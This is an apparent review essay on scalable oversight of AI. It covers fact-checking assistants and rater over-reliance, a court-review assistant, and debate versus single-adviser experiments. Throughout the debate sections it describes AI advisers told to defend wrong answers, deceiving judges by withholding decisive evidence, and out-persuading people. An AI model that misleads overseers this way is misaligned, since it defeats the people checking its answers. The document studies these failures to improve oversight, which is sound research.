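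Dividing the work was associated with better results in the newer analysis, though the researchers caution that other features of those experiments might explain the improvement. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, and a model from another company checked further samples. The researchers acknowledge that these checks do not establish accuracy against an independent standard.

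### Nine forms of help

Next, Jain and colleagues tested whether the checker could help people judge the doubtful sentences. People were already more accurate than the checker on those sentences, but its searches could turn up useful material even when its conclusion was wrong.

Nine groups of raters each worked with a different form of help, and a tenth group worked with none. Eight of the forms showed different selections from the checker's output, which consisted of search results, chosen quotations, reasoning about each claim, verdicts and a confidence score. The ninth showed two outputs with arguments for opposite verdicts. All the assisted raters saw warnings that the help could be wrong.

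The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for the forms with the clearest published figures. Every form with quotations also included the search results.

| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Checker's verdict right | Checker's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
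| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

The "about 45%" is calculated from the other two figures in its row. People without help scored 61.5%, so showing raters the checker's reasoning and verdicts lowered their accuracy by about 16 percentage points on the sentences where the checker was wrong. The study uses this drop to measure over-reliance. The drop is a difference between groups, so it can't show whether a particular rater would have reached the right verdict alone.

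An assistant's overall effect depends on how often it is right. The checker was right on 60.5% of these sentences and wrong on 39.5%, so for raters who saw the quotations:

0.605 × 79.3 + 0.395 × 64.0 ≈ 73.3

This matches the reported result. The same calculation for unassisted raters gives

0.605 × 71.3 + 0.395 × 61.5 ≈ 67.4

which agrees, within rounding, with the 67.3% in the paper's appendix. A chart caption in the paper gives 69.3%, which doesn't fit the other figures and is probably a slip.

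Seeing the checker's reasoning and verdicts raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the checker was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. On these sentences the two effects nearly cancelled, leaving a gain of about 2.5 points that was not statistically significant. If the checker had been right 95% of the time and both effects had stayed the same size, accuracy would have risen by about 13 points. Help that works well on ordinary sentences may therefore be a poor choice for the difficult ones that reach a person after the split. Large effects that cancel out might also explain why the 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that showing people explanations or confidence scores made no significant difference overall.

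Raters also over-relied on the checker when they saw its overall verdict and confidence without reasoning. When they saw only the verdict, or the reasoning without a verdict, they did somewhat but not significantly worse on the sentences the checker got wrong. Only the quotations significantly improved accuracy when the checker was right without reducing it when the checker was wrong.

The evidence that reasoning and verdicts do harm (p < 0.001) is much stronger than the evidence that quotations help overall (p = 0.023). If quotations had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 2% of the time. The gain from quotations would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for nine comparisons.

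It is also unclear why the quotations did no harm. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the checker's final verdict was right, but a checker can quote sound evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. Suppose a sentence gives the wrong year for a treaty, and the checker finds a page with the correct year but misreads it. A rater who sees only the quotation gets accurate information, yet the case is counted as one where the checker was wrong. The result therefore does not show that raters can resist misleading quotations. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A better test would label the quotations themselves as sound or misleading.

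Raters took longer with every form of help, especially when they saw only search results, probably because there was so much to read. The team also offered some groups a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. Among raters offered the bonus, those without assistance reached 68.9% accuracy and those with quotations 72.4%, a difference too small to be significant. Even when offered the bonus, raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still relied on the checker too much, and did much worse than unassisted raters on the sentences it got wrong.

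### Raters who had practised

The highest accuracy in the study, 91.3%, came from splitting the work and showing people quotations for the doubtful sentences. To reach that figure, the majority vote of assisted raters must have been right on about 85% of the 280 sentences, compared with the 73.3% that individual raters had achieved with the same help. Majority voting explains some of the difference. The team also let people who had taken part before join this run, and suggests that their practice may have contributed. It compares the result with an accuracy of 89.3% from the first wave of raters, so the two-point gain does not isolate the effect of the quotations.

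A later wave gives a fairer comparison, because the team ran the assisted and unassisted groups under matching conditions and opened all of them to experienced raters. Individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of the whole set, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the 280 doubtful sentences they were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier raters who had quotations.

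| Help for the doubtful sentences, later wave | Accuracy after splitting the work, majority vote |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Quotations | 90.5% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

The difference between the first two rows is about four sentences out of 1,918. Showing raters everything, including the confidence score, significantly lowered individual accuracy on the doubtful sentences, from 74.1% to 70.0%. People and the checker together still did better than the checker alone, but the benefit now came from dividing the work between them rather than from the help raters received.

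The team did not randomly assign raters to get practice. Those who came back may have been better at the task from the start, and some had worked on other teams' fact-checking projects. Whatever the reason for their skill, help that seemed useful to one group of raters did not help a more skilled group from the same pool. A developer who tests an assistant on newcomers could therefore overestimate its value to the people who do the work every day, and might gain as much by training the raters.

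### What the reference labels can support

The reference labels also came from people, which raises the circularity objection again. But the labels are an independent check on the assisted judgments, because the trained fact-checkers who supplied them took no part in those judgments. The study is a form of sandwiching, with the fact-checkers as the experts.

The labels can therefore show whether help brings an untrained rater closer to a careful, trained one, but not whether an assisted rater has become better than the fact-checkers, because a rater who correctly overrules a mistaken label is marked wrong. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate. But if 3% were wrong, that would be about 58 sentences, nearly twice the 30 that separated the split from the checker alone.

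Random mistakes in the labels would tend to shrink the measured differences between methods rather than create them. Shared mistakes are more worrying. If the fact-checkers and the Prolific raters both trusted the same popular but mistaken website, the study would count the raters as right and a checker that found a better source as wrong. It would also count an assisted rater who followed the checker as over-relying on it. Such mistakes are probably most common among sentences that are hard to check, so they could exaggerate people's advantage on the 280. The checker may also share some of the labellers' mistakes, since it learned from fact-checks written by other trained raters.

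Some disagreements with the labels may also be about definitions rather than facts. Raters could call a sentence unsupported or disputed, and the analysis counted both as "inaccurate". Under the instructions, an opinion counted as accurate if it was reasonable and widely held. Trained fact-checkers have more practice applying such rules, and a newcomer who learns them will score higher without getting any better at finding the truth.

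The team expects reliable labels to become harder to obtain as models improve, and says there may already be no good way to collect them for some subjects, such as moral reasoning. Leike described the same limit on sandwiching.

### Reviewing court cases

Fact-checking is easier when the reviewer is searching a closed set of documents, because everything they need should be in the file. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) tested an assistant for this kind of checking. A court can issue a default judgment for the party bringing a case when the other side doesn't respond. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt collection cases, and its lawyers have about four minutes to review each one.

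The cases in the study came from companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. California law requires these companies to document, among other things, when the debtor last paid and who has owned the debt since. Each case has about 55 pages of documents. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, retrieves the relevant pages, extracts quotations and tables, and checks that these appear in the file. It then recommends whether to treat each requirement as satisfied, with an explanation and links to the highlighted passages.

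Worledge and colleagues recruited 66 law students and gave them 80 minutes of training. They randomly assigned the students to work with or without the assistant and gave them up to ten minutes per case. Each student was to review 12 cases, for a total of 792 reviews, but the published comparison uses 204 from each group.

Trained research assistants, all law students, produced the reference labels by following detailed guidelines that the team had developed with the court. Three assistants independently reviewed each case, taking about 14 minutes each, and the majority decided whether it met each requirement. Before the team combined their verdicts, the assistants agreed between 88% and 100% of the time, depending on the requirement.

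Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster on average across the seven requirements. The table shows the share of correct decisions on four requirements and the average over all seven, calculated from the published figures.

| Requirement | Student alone | Assistant alone | Student with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, within the legal time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
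| Amount of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Request consistent with the original complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Average of all seven requirements | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Students with the assistant scored higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that the assistant helps students, but much weaker evidence that students improve on the assistant. Students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes, but in a few cases for each requirement they accepted a wrong recommendation where an unassisted student had decided correctly.

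Much of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. When students rejected a case over the date of last payment, they were right 57% of the time with assistance and 41% without it. The results for serious defects are less certain because only 11 of the 204 reviews involved a defect that should have prevented a judgment. Unassisted students rejected about eight of these and assisted students about nine. Assisted students did much better at noticing when a company had asked for more than its complaint allowed, catching 94% of 18 such cases, compared with 61% for unassisted students.

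The court seems to miss many defects. It granted all 92 requests in a random sample, but the team found that six of them had a defect that should have prevented judgment. The students had a checklist and more than twice as much time as court staff, so the comparison is weak evidence of how skilled the staff are.

Unlike the raters who checked Gemini's sentences, the students benefited from seeing explanations and verdicts. One likely reason is that this assistant was right over 90% of the time, and the students saw ordinary cases rather than only those where its confidence was low. They could also check a recommendation quickly by opening the highlighted page, whereas a rater with a quotation from the web still has to decide whether to trust the website. The study had no group that saw the quotations without the recommendations, so it can't show whether the recommendations helped.

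The students were also new to this kind of case and used the assistant in a single session. Court staff often have months of experience, and in the fact-checking study, experienced raters gained nothing from help that had seemed useful to newcomers. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study at the court, which could show whether the benefit lasts and whether staff come to trust the assistant too much.

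## Judging answers about a text the judge has not read

The law students in the court study could open the page behind any recommendation. Researchers can instead withhold the documents to test how well judges do when they depend on their advisers. Usually, the judges answer questions about a long story that they cannot read, or can only skim, while their advisers have the whole text. The story stands in for whatever a very capable AI system might know that its supervisors do not.

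### Where the correct answers come from

Most of these experiments use QuALITY, the collection of questions that Wen and colleagues used in their study of misleading outputs. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers, most with a background in literature or teaching, to write multiple-choice questions about texts of up to 6,000 words. Three quarters of the questions are about short fiction, mainly old science fiction. People then read each text without a time limit and answered its questions. The team used the majority answer as the reference answer, and dropped any question that had no majority answer or that most of these readers found ambiguous.

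Five more people had 45 seconds per question, only long enough to skim or search for a phrase. A question counted as hard if most of them got it wrong, and half of the 6,737 questions were hard by this measure. Debate experiments usually take hard questions and cut the four options to two, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one.

The people who supplied the reference answers had read the whole text and took no part in the later experiments, so neither the judge nor the advisers can influence those answers. Judges can't rely on general knowledge, because the events are invented. The reference answers contain some errors. When three new readers answered each question, their majority answer matched the reference 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% of the time on hard questions. A judge who relies on advisers is unlikely to do better.

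### Short arguments beside a text that judges could skim

The first of these experiments found no benefit from opposed arguments. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had 14 experienced writers read the stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three quotations. Writers earned 10 cents when a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents when the judge chose a wrong answer they had defended, so they had good reason to mislead.

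One question asked what showed a retired space pilot's humility. The correct answer was that he did not realise people in a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer was his behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. A reader in a hurry could easily accept either, because the argument for the wrong answer included genuine quotes showing that he cares little for luxury or prestige.

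The 194 judges were recruited online and had 90 seconds with the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the quotations, and some saw the quotations and the arguments as well. Quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on how the team had picked the wrong option. Adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5 points. In a follow-up survey of 91 judges, nearly a quarter said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

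The arguments may have failed because nobody answered them, so in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the same group paid professional writers to add a rebuttal to each one. The team chose the better half of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. With only the story and quotations, these judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.5%, and otherwise abstained. When they also had the arguments and rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it nearly disappeared when judges had a stronger incentive to abstain. Poor writing doesn't explain the result, since two people who checked a sample of the arguments rated them above 7 out of 10 on average.

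### Questioning an unreliable model

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people question a model instead of reading fixed arguments. This was the first trial of sandwiching, and it used reference answers in place of the experts.

Participants chatted with a 52-billion-parameter assistant from Anthropic. One group had five minutes to answer each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story. Another group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of practice exam questions for students and professionals. All the questions had four options, so guessing would give 25% accuracy.

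| Percentage correct | Exam questions | Questions about a story |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, plain prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best of several methods | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Weighted vote of four people with model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts or careful readers (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model beat its best score by about 10 points on both tasks. This is unusual, because people working with AI generally do worse than the better of the two would alone. The participants' notes suggest how they did it. For stories, they asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the text for it. For exam questions, they asked about each option separately, cleared the conversation between questions, and looked for contradictions. They learned to trust the model's recall of facts but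 not its arithmetic.

The evidence is thin, however, because each column is based on only four people. Bowman and colleagues hired five for each task, but dropped one from each group who did far better than the rest without help (84% on the exam questions and 89% on the stories). They did this because sandwiching requires people who know less than the model, but it also removed the participants who had the least to gain from help. Participants also saw the correct answer after every question, which a real supervisor would not, though they barely improved as they went along.

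On exam questions where the combined vote reached the highest confidence level, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues report that participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims that they could not check. The assistant made mistakes even though it had not been told to mislead anyone.

### One adviser or two

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested advisers who tried to mislead judges. The judges could see only the extracts of the story that their advisers chose to quote. In debates, two advisers defended opposite answers. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser defended the wrong answer half the time and the right one otherwise. The team meant consultancy to represent ordinary human feedback at its worst, when training has taught the model to make wrong answers convincing.

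The advisers in the main experiment were people, because the team wanted stronger debaters than the models available in 2023. The 19 participants, who served as both advisers and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debating team. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of quotation, and an adviser working alone had twice as much. The software highlighted genuine quotations so that nobody could pass off an invented one. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop.

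Judges received a score rather than a simple mark for being right or wrong:

score = log₂ p − 0.05t

Here p is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and t is the number of extra rounds the judge asked for. A judge who puts 80% on the correct answer after two extra rounds scores −0.32 − 0.10 = −0.42. One who puts 50% on each answer at the start scores −1, and one who puts 95% on the wrong answer scores about −4.3. The rule rewards judges for stating their real uncertainty and for not prolonging the exchange.

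Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultations with a single adviser, a difference that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. In the consultations, dishonest advisers, who defended wrong answers, deceived the judge 40% of the time. If honest and dishonest advisers were equally common, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest advisers, and most of their mistakes in consultations must have come from believing dishonest ones.

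Adding an opponent helped mainly because the opponent presented evidence that a dishonest adviser had left out. Single advisers quoted slightly more of the story per round than the two debaters combined, but they chose every passage. In 52% of the consultations that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge never obtained the evidence that would have settled the question. Judges with a single adviser scored −1.24 on average, so they would have done better to declare a toss-up immediately. Judges in debates averaged −0.89 and needed fewer rounds.

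Of the mistakes that remained in debates, 46% happened because the honest debater overlooked useful evidence, and 25% because the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other's claims. A developer could prevent such early stopping by requiring a second round.

Michael and colleagues also ran both conditions with GPT-4 as the adviser and found no benefit from debate. Judges were right 78% of the time when two copies argued opposite sides and 80% when one copy advised them. With a single copy, judges did better when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%), probably because it lied so clumsily that they noticed. GPT-4 also kept repeating quotations.

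The comparison between human debates and consultations has a weakness, because the team collected debates from February 2023 but added single advisers only in June, and the group of participants changed in the meantime. Checks that partly corrected for this supported the result, but random assignment would have been better.

### Making the advisers more persuasive

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got debate between models to work in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each speech and used a model to pick the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds, and a software tool verified the quotations. They started with 30 human judges and, without using the correct answers, kept 21 based on how much the judges agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts.

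People who saw only the question and the two options were right 60% of the time. The table compares the results with one adviser and with two, in this study and the previous one.

| Study | Judges | Advisers | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 88% |
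| Khan and colleagues | Models | GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 76% |

Debate's ten-point advantage for human judges thus appeared twice, with different advisers and judges, but not in the second row. Khan and colleagues had worked much harder on their debaters' instructions and on selecting good speeches, while Michael and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have got the best performance out of GPT-4.

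Letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. However, the judges' confidence helped indicate whether their verdicts were right. Keeping only the verdicts in which judges were at least 75% sure would have retained 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts would have been right.

The study's more surprising result concerns what happens as advisers get better at winning. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

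1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. The ratings depend only on which side the judge chose, so a developer could calculate them without knowing any correct answers. In a tournament of 20 debaters, the more persuasive ones gained more when they defended the right answer than when they defended the wrong one, and pairs of highly rated debaters led judges to more accurate verdicts. With a single adviser the trend ran the other way. Models already defended correct answers well, so selecting for persuasiveness mostly improved their defence of wrong ones.

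If this pattern holds generally, rewarding models for winning debates could make their answers more truthful, whereas rewarding a lone adviser for convincing the judge would do harm. But the judges in this part of the study were all language models, and the evidence from people is indirect. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with skilled human advisers, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% with one adviser, but neither change was statistically significant.

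*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went further by training the debaters, again with model judges. Accuracy rose with the debaters' skill. A comparison between models trained to win debates and models trained to persuade as lone advisers helps explain why. In both cases, the judge read one speech for each answer, and neither speech replied to the other. The judge's verdicts were more accurate with the debate-trained models. Training against an opponent seems to change what a model argues, even when no opponent answers it later.

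All of this assumes that the dishonest side argues as well as it can. Khan and colleagues noticed that their models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer, because earlier training had rewarded honesty. They tried to reduce these concessions but leave open whether debate would work with a model disposed to deceive.

### When the judge lacks skill instead of the text

When a judge has not read a story, one good quotation can supply the missing information. A lack of expertise is harder to remedy. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used nine sets of questions, some of them about a text that only the advisers could see. The rest covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and for these the judge and advisers had the same information. The advisers were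 copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were also models, most of them weaker than the advisers, so the study provides no direct evidence about human judges.

Debate beat a single adviser who was wrong half the time on every type of task. The comparison with a judge who had no adviser at all was less favourable:

| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Text-only questions with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
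| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better with debate | Worse with debate |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same as the advisers) | Better | Worse |

Even where debate helped, judges did better when they read the text themselves. The two middle rows are the most relevant to oversight, because those judges were weaker than the advisers but strong enough to follow them. Debate clearly helped these judges when it supplied information they lacked, but made little or no difference when they needed skill. Kenton and colleagues suspect that ordinary training prepares models to answer questions but not to judge debates, and that practice at judging might improve the results.

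They also questioned the comparison that much of the case for debate depends on, because a real assistant would not defend the wrong answer half the time. They looked separately at the cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have given itself. That answer was correct for 88% of the questions about hidden texts, so a judge who trusted the adviser would usually be right. On these questions, a single adviser led to more accurate verdicts than a debate did.

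The trouble was that judges believed the single adviser about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates they were a little worse at accepting correct answers but much better at rejecting wrong ones. Invented figures show how the balance shifts. Say that with one adviser a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 20% of wrong ones, while in debates the figures are 90% and 50%. For an adviser that is right 88% of the time, accuracy is

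one adviser: 0.88 × 95 + 0.12 × 20 = 86.0%
debate: 0.88 × 90 + 0.12 × 50 = 85.2%

For an adviser that is right 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 65% and 74%. An opponent therefore matters most on questions that the model often gets wrong. It may also matter in training even when overall accuracy is the same, because with these figures the single adviser would earn a reward for 80% of its wrong answers and the debater for only 50%.

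Stronger debaters also led to more accurate verdicts here, but the effect was small and appeared mainly when the judge could not see the text. The steep trend that Khan and colleagues found may be specific to QuALITY.

### Why the arguments helped some judges and not others

Parrish and colleagues suspected that their exchanges were too short, and Michael and colleagues thought that unlimited length kept their debaters honest. Later results are evidence against length as the main explanation. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, Khan and colleagues found that extra rounds did not help model judges, and in the study of trained debaters, one turn worked as well as two. All three tests used model judges, and people may make better use of a reply. Some of the human judges in the 2023 study made mistakes because they did not wait for a reply.

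Quotations helped judges more than arguments did. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, model judges did worse, because an adviser with the wrong answer could make up a different story. Judges did best with quotations and no arguments. Parrish and colleagues had found the same ranking with people two years earlier, and the people who checked Gemini's sentences also gained more from quotations than from two opposing cases. Much of the benefit of a debate seems to come from the parts a judge can verify. Khan and colleagues therefore limit their claim to settings where debaters can present verified evidence, and expect other subjects to need other kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics.

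The studies also differed in what they compared debate with. In 2022, judges who saw no arguments could still skim the story and read well-chosen quotations, so the arguments could add little. In the 2023 and 2024 experiments, a judge without advisers had almost no information, and a judge with one adviser had only what that adviser chose to reveal. The early failures and later successes are compatible because an opponent is useful when someone would otherwise control what the judge sees.

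Debate's advantage over a single adviser who is wrong half the time is the best-replicated result in the area. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the studies by Michael, Khan and Kenton. The stronger claim that debate improves on a judge who already has all the evidence has much less support.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges are unusually open-minded about invented stories. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge started out between 45% and 55% sure of either answer. On a public controversy, a judge may already hold a firm view. *Confirmation bias* (2025) distinguishes two biases that could distort a verdict: confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, and automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct. The paper argues that a judge should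 ideally have no prior view and not know which answer the untrusted model prefers.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on factual claims about COVID-19, about which many held firm beliefs. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate between two AI systems to 70.1% after it. With a single AI adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. These results extend the advantage of opposed advisers to real-world claims and to judges who are not neutral. However, people with mainstream beliefs benefited most, which suggests that debate is less effective for people whose beliefs are furthest from the evidence. Language models acting as judges with various backgrounds reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, so a developer might be tempted to use them in place of people.

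*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) gives a reason for caution about substituting weaker models for human judges. The study recorded what judges believed before each debate, so that knowledge they already had would not count as a benefit. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), which would still leave many wrong verdicts in any training data. The paper also claims that the improvement carried over to related subtopics, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value of 1.0 gives that claim no statistical support.

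AI advisers have become far more persuasive than the GPT-4 that judges caught out in 2023. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and others, drew on 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI systems changed minds more effectively than world-championship debaters who had chosen their own topics, researched them and practised for hours. The experiments measured persuasion, not whether people ended up with true beliefs, so they cannot show how often a judge would reach the wrong verdict. But they make it unsafe to assume a judge will notice when a single model is defending a falsehood.

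Much of the AI systems' advantage came from producing a lot of information quickly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Khan and colleagues similarly capped each transcript at 900 words, so their results do not show how human judges would cope with advisers who can write as much as they like. A cap is easy to maintain, but it offers little protection against omission. The human advisers who deceived judges 40% of the time were limited to 1,500 characters per turn, and they succeeded largely by withholding the decisive passage.
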